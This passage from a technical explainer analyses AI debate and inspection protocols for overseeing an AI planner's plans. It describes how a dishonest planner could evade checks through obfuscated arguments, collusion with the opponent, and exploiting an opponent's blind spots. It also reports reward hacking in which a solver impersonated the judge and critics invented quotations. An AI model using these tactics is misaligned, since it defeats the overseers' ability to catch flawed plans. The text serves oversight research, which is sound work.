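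These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who never miss an error. They also assume that a query to the input returns the truth, so the judge can't be mistaken about the step it finally inspects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of limited debaters and tests with real language models as open problems.

### Four pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six pixels, chosen at random from those that weren't black. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other, the liar, for a wrong one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. Both planned their moves by simulating 10,000 continuations with direct access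 to the judge, so the liar was a strong opponent.

In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and the judge chose between the two claimed digits. The honest debater played a separate contest against each of the nine possible lies, and lost the image if it lost any of them. In a harder version, the liar did not name a digit, and won if the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong.

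| Pixels shown | Chosen at random | Debate, lie fixed in advance | Debate, lie free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The judge's effort was equal throughout because it always saw the same number of pixels, but its task differed: it chose among ten digits with random pixels and between two with a fixed lie. The last column is therefore the fairest comparison. There, debate still gained 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six, even though a liar chose half of the pixels.

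The drop from the third column to the fourth shows how much commitment matters. A liar that can change its story is like a planner that writes the children of a node only after learning where the opponent is heading. Such a planner could show the judge harmless steps and execute others. The overseer has to fix the tree before the opponent speaks and make sure the agent executes only that tree.

### When true facts mislead the judge

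The pixel debaters sometimes misled the judge even though they could make only true statements. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study this problem with a model they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, such as whether each step of a plan is sound, and the question is the value of some function $f$ of those features. Each debater gives an answer, then truthfully reveals one feature per turn for $N$ turns. The judge updates its estimate of $f$ correctly on the revealed values but ignores that the debaters selected them. Each debater's reward is how much closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate than its opponent's answer is.

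If $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, the best strategies lead to the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. If $f$ depends on $N+1$ features, the judge's error can reach its maximum.

Their example of an unfair question is the AND aggregator. Suppose the judge begins by treating each of 16 steps as equally likely to be sound or flawed, and all 16 are sound. The planner uses its ten turns to reveal ten sound steps, while the opponent uses its turns to reveal irrelevant facts. The judge now believes that the plan is entirely sound with probability $1/2^6$, or 1.6%, and wrongly rejects it.

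A single inspection was enough for the same kind of tree under cross-examination, because the judge concludes that there is no flaw if the opponent fails to produce one. In feature debate, the judge draws no conclusion from that failure.

This matters in the running example when approving a flawed plan loses 5, which puts the threshold for approval at a 16.7% chance of a flaw. Suppose the opponent points to a step in D, which proves to be sound. An overseer who treats the step as one chosen arbitrarily lowers its estimate from 20% to 19.6% and rejects. An overseer who knows that the opponent finds flaws with probability $g$ calculates

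$$\frac{0.2(1-g)}{1-0.2g},$$

which is below 16.7% when $g$ is above 20%. To get anything from a failed objection, the overseer therefore needs some idea of how good the opponent is.

Kovařík and Carey describe two more problems. First, some questions can't be settled until the judge has seen every relevant fact. If several steps of the migration each swap the day and month in every date, the dates come out right only if the number of swaps is even. A judge who has seen all but one of the steps either still has no idea whether the dates are right or changes their mind with each step revealed. Second, on other questions, a debater can stall. It might say truthfully that step 9 deletes a backup, which forces the planner to use a turn showing that step 3 made another copy. Enough objections like this use up the planner's turns, and the judge goes with a first impression.

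They also propose testing for such failures by running the debate with the order of speakers reversed. If the result depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from the truth. Debate works better when each feature is independent evidence. Both debaters then do best to use their strongest evidence, and if they present it first, the judge can stop once the losing side's remaining turns could no longer change the outcome.

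### Debates between language models

Most experiments with language models compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer unopposed. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Khan and others found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters could read the passage a question was about. Kenton and others found smaller gains that year on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where the judge could see everything.

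An overseer reviewing a long plan falls between these two kinds of experiment, because it can open any step but will leave most of them unread. The unread steps are in effect hidden, so the experiments with hidden passages are closer to the problem of choosing where to look. Those with visible tasks are closer to the problem of judging a step once it is open.

Elasky and colleagues studied the visible case. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and examined samples of its correct verdicts to see whether it had checked the solution for itself.

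| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4, not significant | 82%, 31% |
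| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2, not significant | 67%, 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

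The comparison holds up fairly well on effort. Adding a second consultant gave the judge as much to read but did not close the gap on the programming problems. Later rebuttals made no measurable difference either, as a judge who read the solution and a single critique did as well as one who read a full debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from one independent objection, which is all the allocation rule for plans requires.

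In these experiments the proposer did not learn from the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let it learn in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one of the few studies in which the checked model adapts to the check. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition mathematics problems, using a smaller model with fixed weights as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, the trained model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell.

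The baseline solver learned to exploit the judge. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic present, accuracy peaked later but then held up. The peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, while training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The debate judge also read a critique of at most 150 words, so the judging effort was nearly equal.

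The critic itself could mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote at length and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver then helped, though it had added nothing with the stronger judge. They also report that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others, the solver's accuracy rose while the critic won with spurious objections.

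Evidence from human judges is thinner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single consultant. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be a return to chance, and 57.6% is not far above it. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, judgments made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence were right 75% of the time, but these were only 27.6% of the total.

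AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges could often answer correctly before reading anything, so debate had little room to raise their accuracy and could lower it.

Results also depend on the form of the exchange. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports higher judge accuracy with debate than with consultancy throughout. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the contest with a joint effort to reduce a disagreement to points that a weak judge can verify, and reports an average accuracy improvement of 12.9%.

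### What has to go right

In the running example, let $d$ be the probability that the judge recognises a flaw that the opponent has pointed to, and $e$ the probability that the judge wrongly upholds an objection to a sound plan. When approving a flawed plan loses 3, the expected value is

$$0.8(1-e) - 0.6(1-gd).$$

With $g = 0.9$, $d = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, this is 0.55, well above the 0.35 from four flawless random inspections.

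Both $d$ and $e$ depend on the judge. If the judge recognised flaws only as often as Anthropic's testers did, even a perfect opponent would expose 13.6% of them, compared with 3.4% for four random inspections. In practice $d$ should be higher, because an overseer who inspects one step instead of four can spend longer on it and use the opponent's explanation. But that explanation can also raise $e$, because an opponent whose reward depends on rejection will pick the sound step that looks worst and make the best case against it, as the critics did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

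Some steps are also hard to judge however small they are. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate that starts with a proof thousands of pages long and ends at one inference in a field the judge has never studied. The judge may be able to check the logic without understanding the terms, but whether people do this reliably is an open question. Irving and colleagues also worry that people will cling to what they already believe, whatever the opponent says.

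Debate fails completely if the opponent and the planner collude. The opponent points to a sound step, the judge clears it, and the flawed plan goes through. Opposed rewards are meant to prevent this, and Kovařík and Carey warn that any scheme in which both AIs can gain together gives each a reason to keep quiet about the other. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both roles so that neither is stronger, but two copies of one model may share aims and blind spots.

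An overseer can limit the damage by spending one inspection on the step the opponent chooses and the other three on random steps. If the opponent's step is sound, the three random inspections have a 20% chance of finding a flaw among the remaining 15 steps. The detection probability is then $0.2 + 0.8g$, assuming again that the judge recognises every flaw it opens. Against a colluding opponent, this is 20%, compared with 25% for four random inspections. The mixture does better than random inspection alone once $g$ exceeds 6.25%.

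The opponent's ability also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between players of unequal strength. At a gap of 400 Elo points, or about ten wins for every loss in chess, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. All four rates fell as the overseen system became stronger.

An opponent's average success rate can mislead the overseer. If the opponent finds 90% of the flaws in a set of test plans but always misses one particular kind, a planner that knows this will use that kind every time. The planner may even be able to write an obfuscated argument, which certainly contains a flaw but not one that any available opponent can locate.

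## When the opposing AI cannot find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated each other, dishonest debaters could often build obfuscated arguments. The honest debater knew that such an argument was wrong but did not know which part to attack.

### How the problem appeared in human debates

The debates were about physics problems. The judges had passed a test of careful reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debated problems were hard for them. Barnes and Christiano first closed several loopholes. One was that a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and choose a convenient meaning later. If the debaters are AI systems, this can be prevented by saving a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and letting the opponent question the copy later. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it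 can't tell which meaning would help.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they studied. At the early branching points, it was unclear which half of the argument contained the mistake.

To build an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It uses the sub-claim to support the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily.

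Barnes and Christiano also give an exact version in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if $A$ is true, only the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, only the first claim is false. Nobody can tell which claim is false without knowing whether $A$ is true. The debater then splits each claim in the same way with a new statement. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

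Another example uses a very large number that a quick test shows is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime and makes two claims: it has no factor below $X$, and it has no factor above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is wrong but can't always say which. If it could, it could narrow the range until it found a factor, which is too hard for any known method. Barnes and Christiano think debate could handle this case because the honest debater might convince the judge that the proof behind the quick test is far easier to check than the factors are to find, whereas the physics arguments had no such obvious sign that something was wrong.

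### Why the opponent is reduced to guessing

Suppose the opponent in the running example knows that the migration plan is flawed but has no idea which step is flawed. The step it names then has a 1/16 chance of being flawed, the same as a step drawn at random. In the tree with 10,000 leaves, that chance is 1/10,000.

The opponent's certainty would be enough to reject the plan if the overseer could trust it. But a dishonest opponent could also say of a sound plan, "there is a flaw somewhere, but I don't know where." The overseer would reject sound plans by accepting this objection and approve flawed ones by ignoring it. Spot checks hardly help, because almost every step in an obfuscated plan is fine, so the overseer will rarely find a difference between it and a sound one.

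The judge can't identify dishonest arguments by their length or complexity either. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two honest arguments, and one tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, and they think requiring that much confidence is probably unreasonable.

A commenter on the post suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. But an expert may find an argument suspicious only because it feels messier than the usual way of solving such problems. That feeling comes from long experience and is hard to turn into steps a judge can check.

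Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if searching it at random would find a flaw if its conclusion were false. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that only many flaws together could make its conclusion false. Later researchers have developed both possibilities.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires an argument that the debaters can write out in full. The planner writes every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. The opponent predicts how a person would judge each step and names one that a person would reject. A human then judges that step.

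The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, and can win even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. If the argument takes $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory to check, the debaters' time grows in proportion to $T \log T$ and the judge's in proportion to $S \log T$. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

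If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins. If their answers vary at random, the honest debater wins with a fixed probability above one half, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the outcome more reliable. The main assumption is that both AIs can predict human judgments from what they learned in training. After training, no human takes part, and the overseer relies on the planner's answer unless the opponent objects.

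The length of the written argument limits this method. Li and colleagues point out that the method can reduce the human judgments for a tree with $q^d$ leaves to one, but the debaters still need time proportional to $q^d$. With ten children per node and 12 levels, the tree has a trillion leaves, and a debater checking a million per second would need more than 11 days. Three more levels would raise that to about 32 years.

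This limit matters more for the arguments that support the plan than for the plan itself. The leaves of a plan are actions that the agent will carry out one by one, so an AI can usually list them all, and another AI can read them. But a single step such as "install the new access rules" may be safe only if no combination of user accounts can reach private records. An argument that the step is safe could have far more leaves than the plan has steps, and is more likely to contain an obfuscated flaw.

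### Asking the opponent for probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) ask the opponent only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, not to find the flaw. The planner (the prover) divides its claim into sub-claims, and the opponent (the estimator) gives a probability for each. The planner then picks a sub-claim, says whether the opponent's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides that sub-claim further. These steps repeat until a human judges the last claim.

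If $p$ is the estimator's probability that the last claim is true, the planner's reward in that round is

$$a\,(v - p),$$

where $v$ is 1 if the human finds the claim true and 0 if not, and $a$ is 1 if the planner called the probability too low, −1 if it called it too high, and 0 if it made no objection. The estimator loses whatever the planner gains.

Suppose one of the 16 steps in the migration plan is flawed and neither AI knows which. The estimator says that each step is sound with probability 15/16. The planner picks a step and objects that this probability is too low. It gains 1/16 if the step is sound, which happens 15 times out of 16, and loses 15/16 if the step is flawed. The planner's average gain is therefore zero, so the estimator can avoid losing on average without finding the flaw.

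A planner that can locate the flaw could do better by always picking a sound step. To counter this, the estimator can query the planner's network and use the same information. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every planner there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and whose probabilities the planner can't distinguish from the truth on average.

The earlier rounds check the estimator's consistency. If it first gives branch A a 90% probability of being sound, but its probabilities for the four steps imply only 50%, the planner can earn a reward by predicting the direction of the discrepancy. Rewards grow from one round to the next, so an estimator that misreports early loses more when the planner later exposes it than it gained by misreporting. There is also a small initial reward for agreeing with the estimator's first guess about the whole claim.

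The protocol requires the planner's argument to be stable. A node is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon$, its answer is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$ whenever each child's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. An AND node with four children has $\rho = 4$, because four 1% risks can add up to 4%.

With $d$ levels, an honest planner that has a stable argument and can answer all of its sub-claims expects a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. A planner that answers only a share $s$ of questions correctly expects at most

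$$\frac{s}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where the designer can make $\eta$ as small as desired by giving the estimator more computation. For the migration plan, with $\rho = 4$ and two levels, the honest planner expects at least 1/64. A planner that is right half the time expects at most $1/128 + \eta$, so $\eta$ has to be well below 1/128 for honesty to pay clearly better.

The computation grows with $1/\eta^2$ and with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ children per node, because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of answers. The factor $2^{3q}$ is 4,096 for four children and about a billion for ten, so nodes must have few children.

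Stability matters only for approving sound plans. If a planner uses an unstable argument, the estimator can still defeat it, so the overseer may reject a sound plan but doesn't become easier to deceive. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The guarantees given here come from the corrected version of July 2026.

An informed planner could exploit two weaknesses in the guarantee. First, it holds only on average over many questions, so the planner could still win with a false answer on a rare but important one. Second, there is a good estimator for every planner, but it may no longer be good enough if the planner changes its strategy after the estimator's training ends. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the planner. The proof's procedure for constructing the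 estimator also needs access to the true answers, so ordinary training would have to find one instead. The paper reports no experiments that test whether it can.

### Measuring how few lies it takes

Li and colleagues remove both weaknesses with a rule that depends only on the argument's structure. The rule is based on fractional block sensitivity, which measures how thinly a planner can spread false answers over a node's children and still change the node's answer.

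Suppose the planner gives answers $z_1, \dots, z_q$ for the $q$ children of a node, and the aggregator $f$ combines them into an answer for the node. A set of children $B$ is a sensitive block if changing all the answers in $B$ would change the result of $f$. The fractional block sensitivity is then

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \max_{w \ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_B w_B \;:\; \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \text{ for every child } i \Big\},$$

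where each sensitive block $B$ has a weight $w_B$. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Its solution describes the planner's best way to hide. If the planner draws a block at random in proportion to these weights and lies about every child in it, no child's answer is false with a probability above $1/\mathrm{fbs}$.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. Here it is

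$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f) = \min_{t \ge 0} \Big\{ \sum_i t_i \;:\; \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive block } B \Big\}.$$

The dual gives each child a weight $t_i$ so that the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. The checker's best search is to pick child $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$, which lands in any given sensitive block with probability at least $1/\mathrm{fbs}$. A node is $\rho$-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most $\rho$.

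A majority claim shows how much this number can vary. Suppose the planner reports that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of those reports are wrong, so the dual gives each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and the others a weight of 0. The weights total 66/17, or about 3.9, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a false report at least about 26% of the time. For larger collections with the same two-thirds margin, the sensitivity approaches 4, which corresponds to the earlier chance of 1/4.

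| Papers reported as supporting, out of 99 | False reports needed to create the majority | Fractional block sensitivity | Least chance that one check finds a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

In the last row, each of the 50 papers is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1.

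The best weights can be unequal. Suppose that shutting down the old server is safe if the data transfer is complete and at least two of three backups work, and the planner claims that the transfer is complete and all three backups work. The shutdown is unsafe if the transfer is incomplete or at least two backups fail. The dual gives the transfer a weight of 1 and each backup a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5. The checker should therefore inspect the transfer 40% of the time and each backup 20% of the time, which catches a false conclusion with probability at least 40%. If the checker chose among the four claims with equal probability, an informed planner would lie about the transfer and be caught only 25% of the time.

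### The protocol step by step

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the number of levels $d$ and a limit $\rho$ on sensitivity. The planner states its answer to the main question, such as "the plan is sound". At each level:

1. The planner divides the current claim into $q$ sub-claims and commits to an answer for each. Combined by the aggregator, these must give the answer it has already committed to for the current claim, or it loses immediately.
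2. The opponent solves the dual linear program. If the sensitivity is above $\rho$, the opponent has shown that the argument depends too heavily on a few answers, and the planner loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one sub-claim at random, using the program's weights, and the process repeats with that sub-claim.

At the bottom, a human judges the last claim, and the planner wins if its answer agrees with the human's.

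The opponent doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false, so an obfuscated argument gives the planner no advantage. An ordinary computer program could do the opponent's work, which would also remove the risk of collusion between two AIs. The linear program can be hard to solve when a node has many children, since 99 children have about $6 \times 10^{29}$ possible blocks. Simple aggregators such as AND and majority avoid this problem because their symmetry makes the weights easy to work out.

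### How often the protocol catches a lie

Li and colleagues prove that if the planner's main answer is false, it loses each run with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. At a node that the planner answered falsely, let $B$ be the set of children that it also answered falsely. The aggregator gives the false answer when applied to the planner's answers for the children, but would give the true answer if those in $B$ were corrected, so $B$ is a sensitive block.

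The dual gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most $\rho$. The random draw therefore lands in $B$ with probability at least $1/\rho$. If it does, the planner is again defending a false answer one level further down, and the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels, the chance of arriving at a false leaf is at least

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{\rho} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{\rho}}_{d \text{ times}} = \rho^{-d}.$$

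If the planner breaks one of the rules along the way, it loses even sooner.

For the earlier three-level tree of two-thirds majorities, the chance of catching a false claim is again 1/64 per run. The overseer can repeat the protocol and reject the claim if the planner loses any run. Reaching 95% confidence of catching a false claim takes 191 runs, or about 16 hours at five minutes per judgment. Checking all 970,299 leaves would take about 81,000 hours.

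Repetition makes the method sensitive to mistakes by the human judge, who the proof assumes is always right. If a judge wrongly faults 1% of sound leaves, 191 runs have an 85% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A sensible overseer would therefore recheck any leaf it faults before rejecting the claim, which takes little extra work because few leaves are faulted.

If an honest planner knows the right answer at every node and has an argument that stays within the sensitivity limit, it wins every run, whatever the opponent does.

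### Why it doesn't help the planner to know the weights

An informed planner can solve the same linear program to learn exactly how likely the opponent is to draw each child, then look for the sensitive block with the smallest total weight. But every sensitive block, including the one it picks, has a total weight of at least 1. If the planner lies about fewer children than a sensitive block requires, the node's true answer doesn't change and the planner gains nothing.

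The planner commits to an answer for the chosen child before it learns the random draw. It may wait to see the draw before it writes the next level, but waiting doesn't help, because if its answer for the child is false, every way of dividing that claim must contain another false answer.

In ordinary debate, the overseer has to settle the whole tree before the opponent speaks. Li and colleagues don't require this, but the claims must still be about something definite. "Branch A is sound" has no fixed truth value if the planner can decide later what branch A contains. So if an agent will carry out the plan, the overseer must still settle the actions in advance, even if the arguments for their safety can come later.

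The guarantee also holds for each individual question. The opponent can follow the same published procedure for every planner, whereas the estimator in prover-estimator debate had to adapt whenever the planner changed.

### Why no other choice of checks can do much better

Li and colleagues prove a matching limit for a checker that can see the whole tree, choose each leaf after learning the earlier results, and get help from an honest opponent. The checker can find out whether a leaf is true only by querying it, and no two leaves contain the same question. If every node has a fractional block sensitivity of at least $\rho$ when all its children have their true answers, then some set of changes to the leaves reverses the answer at the root, yet $m$ queries distinguish the changed tree from the original with an advantage of at most $m\rho^{-d}$.

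To find these leaves, we record how likely the checker is to query each leaf when all of the planner's claims are true. These probabilities add up to at most $m$. We then use the weights $w$ from the first linear program to choose where to put the false answers. A block drawn in proportion to $w$ includes each child with probability at most $1/\rho$. So however the checker divides its queries among the children, at least one sensitive block receives at most $1/\rho$ of the queries.

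We choose such a block at the root, then another inside each chosen child, and so on down to the leaves. The selected leaves receive at most $\rho^{-d}$ of the checker's queries, and changing them all reverses the answer at the root. Until the checker queries one of them, its query results are the same as if nothing had changed.

A checker that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in both cases therefore needs at least $(1-2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ queries. For any fixed level of confidence, the protocol needs a number of queries proportional to $\rho^d$, so no other method in this setting can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

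For the migration plan, the aggregator is AND. Each child is a sensitive block by itself, so each has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 4 at each of the two levels. One run is then a random descent from the root, with a 1/16 chance of finding a single flaw, and four queries find it with probability at most 4/16, or 25%. Four different steps drawn at random reach 25%, while four independent runs reach 22.8% because they can visit the same step twice. Random inspection of different steps is therefore the best possible rule here, unless the overseer has other information about where the flaw is.

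A capable opponent is such a source. In the previous section, it needed only one human inspection to expose any flaw. This is consistent with the limit, because the limit applies to the opponent's and the human's queries combined, and the opponent had already judged all 16 steps. An opponent can save human time this way only if it can judge the leaves and there are few enough for it to read.

### What stable arguments leave out

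The protocol saves the most work when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$. When a node combines its children with AND, $\rho$ equals $q$, so $\rho^d$ equals the number of leaves and the overseer saves nothing. If the overseer sets the limit at 4 and each node has ten children that must all be sound, the planner loses before anyone inspects a step, even if the plan is perfect.

Requiring stability excludes most plans that an agent will carry out, since one harmful step is usually enough to ruin them. It also excludes long mathematical proofs, where every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts in a formal proof language such as Lean, and using debate for conclusions that rest on a large body of uncertain evidence. Stability is a reasonable requirement for such conclusions, because people should doubt a conclusion that depends on 50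 uncertain judgments all being right, even when nobody is lying.

A planner can sometimes make a plan more stable by adding safeguards. Suppose each branch of the migration plan had a backup that could undo the damage from any one bad step, so that a branch failed only if two of its four steps were flawed. The sensitivity of a branch would fall from 4 to 2, and a single run would catch a failing plan with probability 1/8 instead of 1/16. Four different steps drawn at random would include at least one of the two flaws 45% of the time. If the planner only claims that the backup can undo any single mistake, the overseer has to inspect that claim too, because the plan depends on it.

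Li and colleagues leave open whether some protocol can go beyond this limit. Their proof treats human judgment as a black box that gives answers without showing how it reaches them. Some classical results in computer science avoid similar limits by using the code of the procedure being checked, but nobody has the code for human judgment. A protocol might instead use the opponent's ability to answer the same questions as the planner, or exploit the limits on the planner's computing power.

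### Checking a robust argument without an opponent

If random checks can do most of the verification, the overseer may not need a second AI. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether developers can rely on having two equally capable AIs, one of which is truthful. They design proofs in which a single AI answers to the overseer.

The method applies to a long computation that repeatedly consults an outside source, such as human judgment or a large database. The computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its result stays the same when up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the source's answers are wrong. In the version for robust computations that uses the fewest resources, the AI runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and then sends the overseer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint lets the AI later reveal any single entry and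 prove that it was in the record from the start.

Next, the AI gives a short cryptographic proof that the recorded answers lead to the result it claims. The overseer doesn't have to repeat the calculation, but the proof doesn't show that the recorded answers are true. So the overseer picks some entries at random, asks the AI to reveal them, and checks them against the source. If they are all correct, most of the record is probably correct. The result is then probably correct too, because it is robust to a few wrong entries.

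The number of checks is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the length of the record. If a false result requires more than 5% of the answers to be false, 59 random checks find at least one false answer 95% of the time. This version assumes that the AI can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against an AI with unlimited computing power, but it needs more rounds of communication, and more checks if later questions depend on earlier answers.

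Robustness is closely related to low fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues note that an $\varepsilon$-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about $1/\varepsilon$, and that equal weights are enough to achieve this. Their protocol can use unequal weights, as in the example of the data transfer and the three backups.

The two methods also treat fragile arguments differently. Chen and colleagues' single-AI proof assumes that the computation is robust, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol tests the planner's argument at every node. Suppose 4,999 of 9,999 papers support a conclusion, and a dishonest planner changes one answer to report a majority of 5,000. A check of 59 random papers finds the false answer only 0.6% of the time. The single-AI proof doesn't cover this case, because a computation that one answer can reverse isn't robust. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a claimed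 majority of 5,000 out of 9,999 has a sensitivity of 5,000, so the planner loses immediately. An overseer who uses the single-AI proof must therefore establish robustness separately.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people can make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't make a single flawed step easier to find. Suppose five people answer a question about each of the 16 steps in the migration plan, which gives 80 answers. If one step is flawed and all five would say so, the planner has to falsify three of their answers to make the plan look sound. Checking one answer at random finds a false one with probability 3/80, or 3.75%, compared with 6.25% when the record contains one answer per step.

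Chen and colleagues also describe a proof that doesn't require robustness and needs only one query to the source, but the source must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula with a simple algebraic structure. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes a false record. A database can be converted into this form, which might help an overseer check whether a plan correctly describes an existing table of access rights. No one knows how to convert a person's judgment that a step is safe.

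## Allocating inspections against the worst-case planner

Uniform random inspection protects every step equally, which is the best an overseer can guarantee when every flaw would do the same damage. But in most plans, some steps can do much more damage than others, and the overseer may have to open several branches to reach the steps it cares about. The overseer can use game theory to calculate inspection probabilities for such plans, assuming the planner knows those probabilities and hides its flaw where the expected harm is greatest.

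### The inspection game

An overseer with four inspections and 16 steps can choose any of 1,820 sets of steps. Let $x_S$ be the probability that it inspects the set $S$. The planner knows these probabilities but not the draw, and it puts its flaw in step $i$ with probability $y_i$. A flaw in step $i$ does harm $h_i$ if the overseer misses it, so the expected harm is

$$L(x,y) = \sum_i y_i\, h_i \sum_{S \not\ni i} x_S.$$

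The overseer wants $L$ to be small and the planner wants it to be large. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side has a value $v$ such that

$$\min_x \max_y L(x,y) = \max_y \min_x L(x,y) = v.$$

The left-hand side gives the result when the planner knows the overseer's rule and responds to it, and the right-hand side gives the result when the overseer knows the planner's hiding pattern and responds to that. The two results are equal if both players can randomise, so neither the overseer nor the planner loses anything by revealing its probabilities first. An overseer that uses the left-hand solution can publish its rule, because that solution was calculated for a planner that knows the rule.

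The two sides of the equation are also dual linear programs. One gives the overseer's best probabilities and the other gives the planner's. *Randomized Binary and Tree Search under Pressure* (Caracci, Dürr and Verschae, 2024) sets out such a pair for a related search game.

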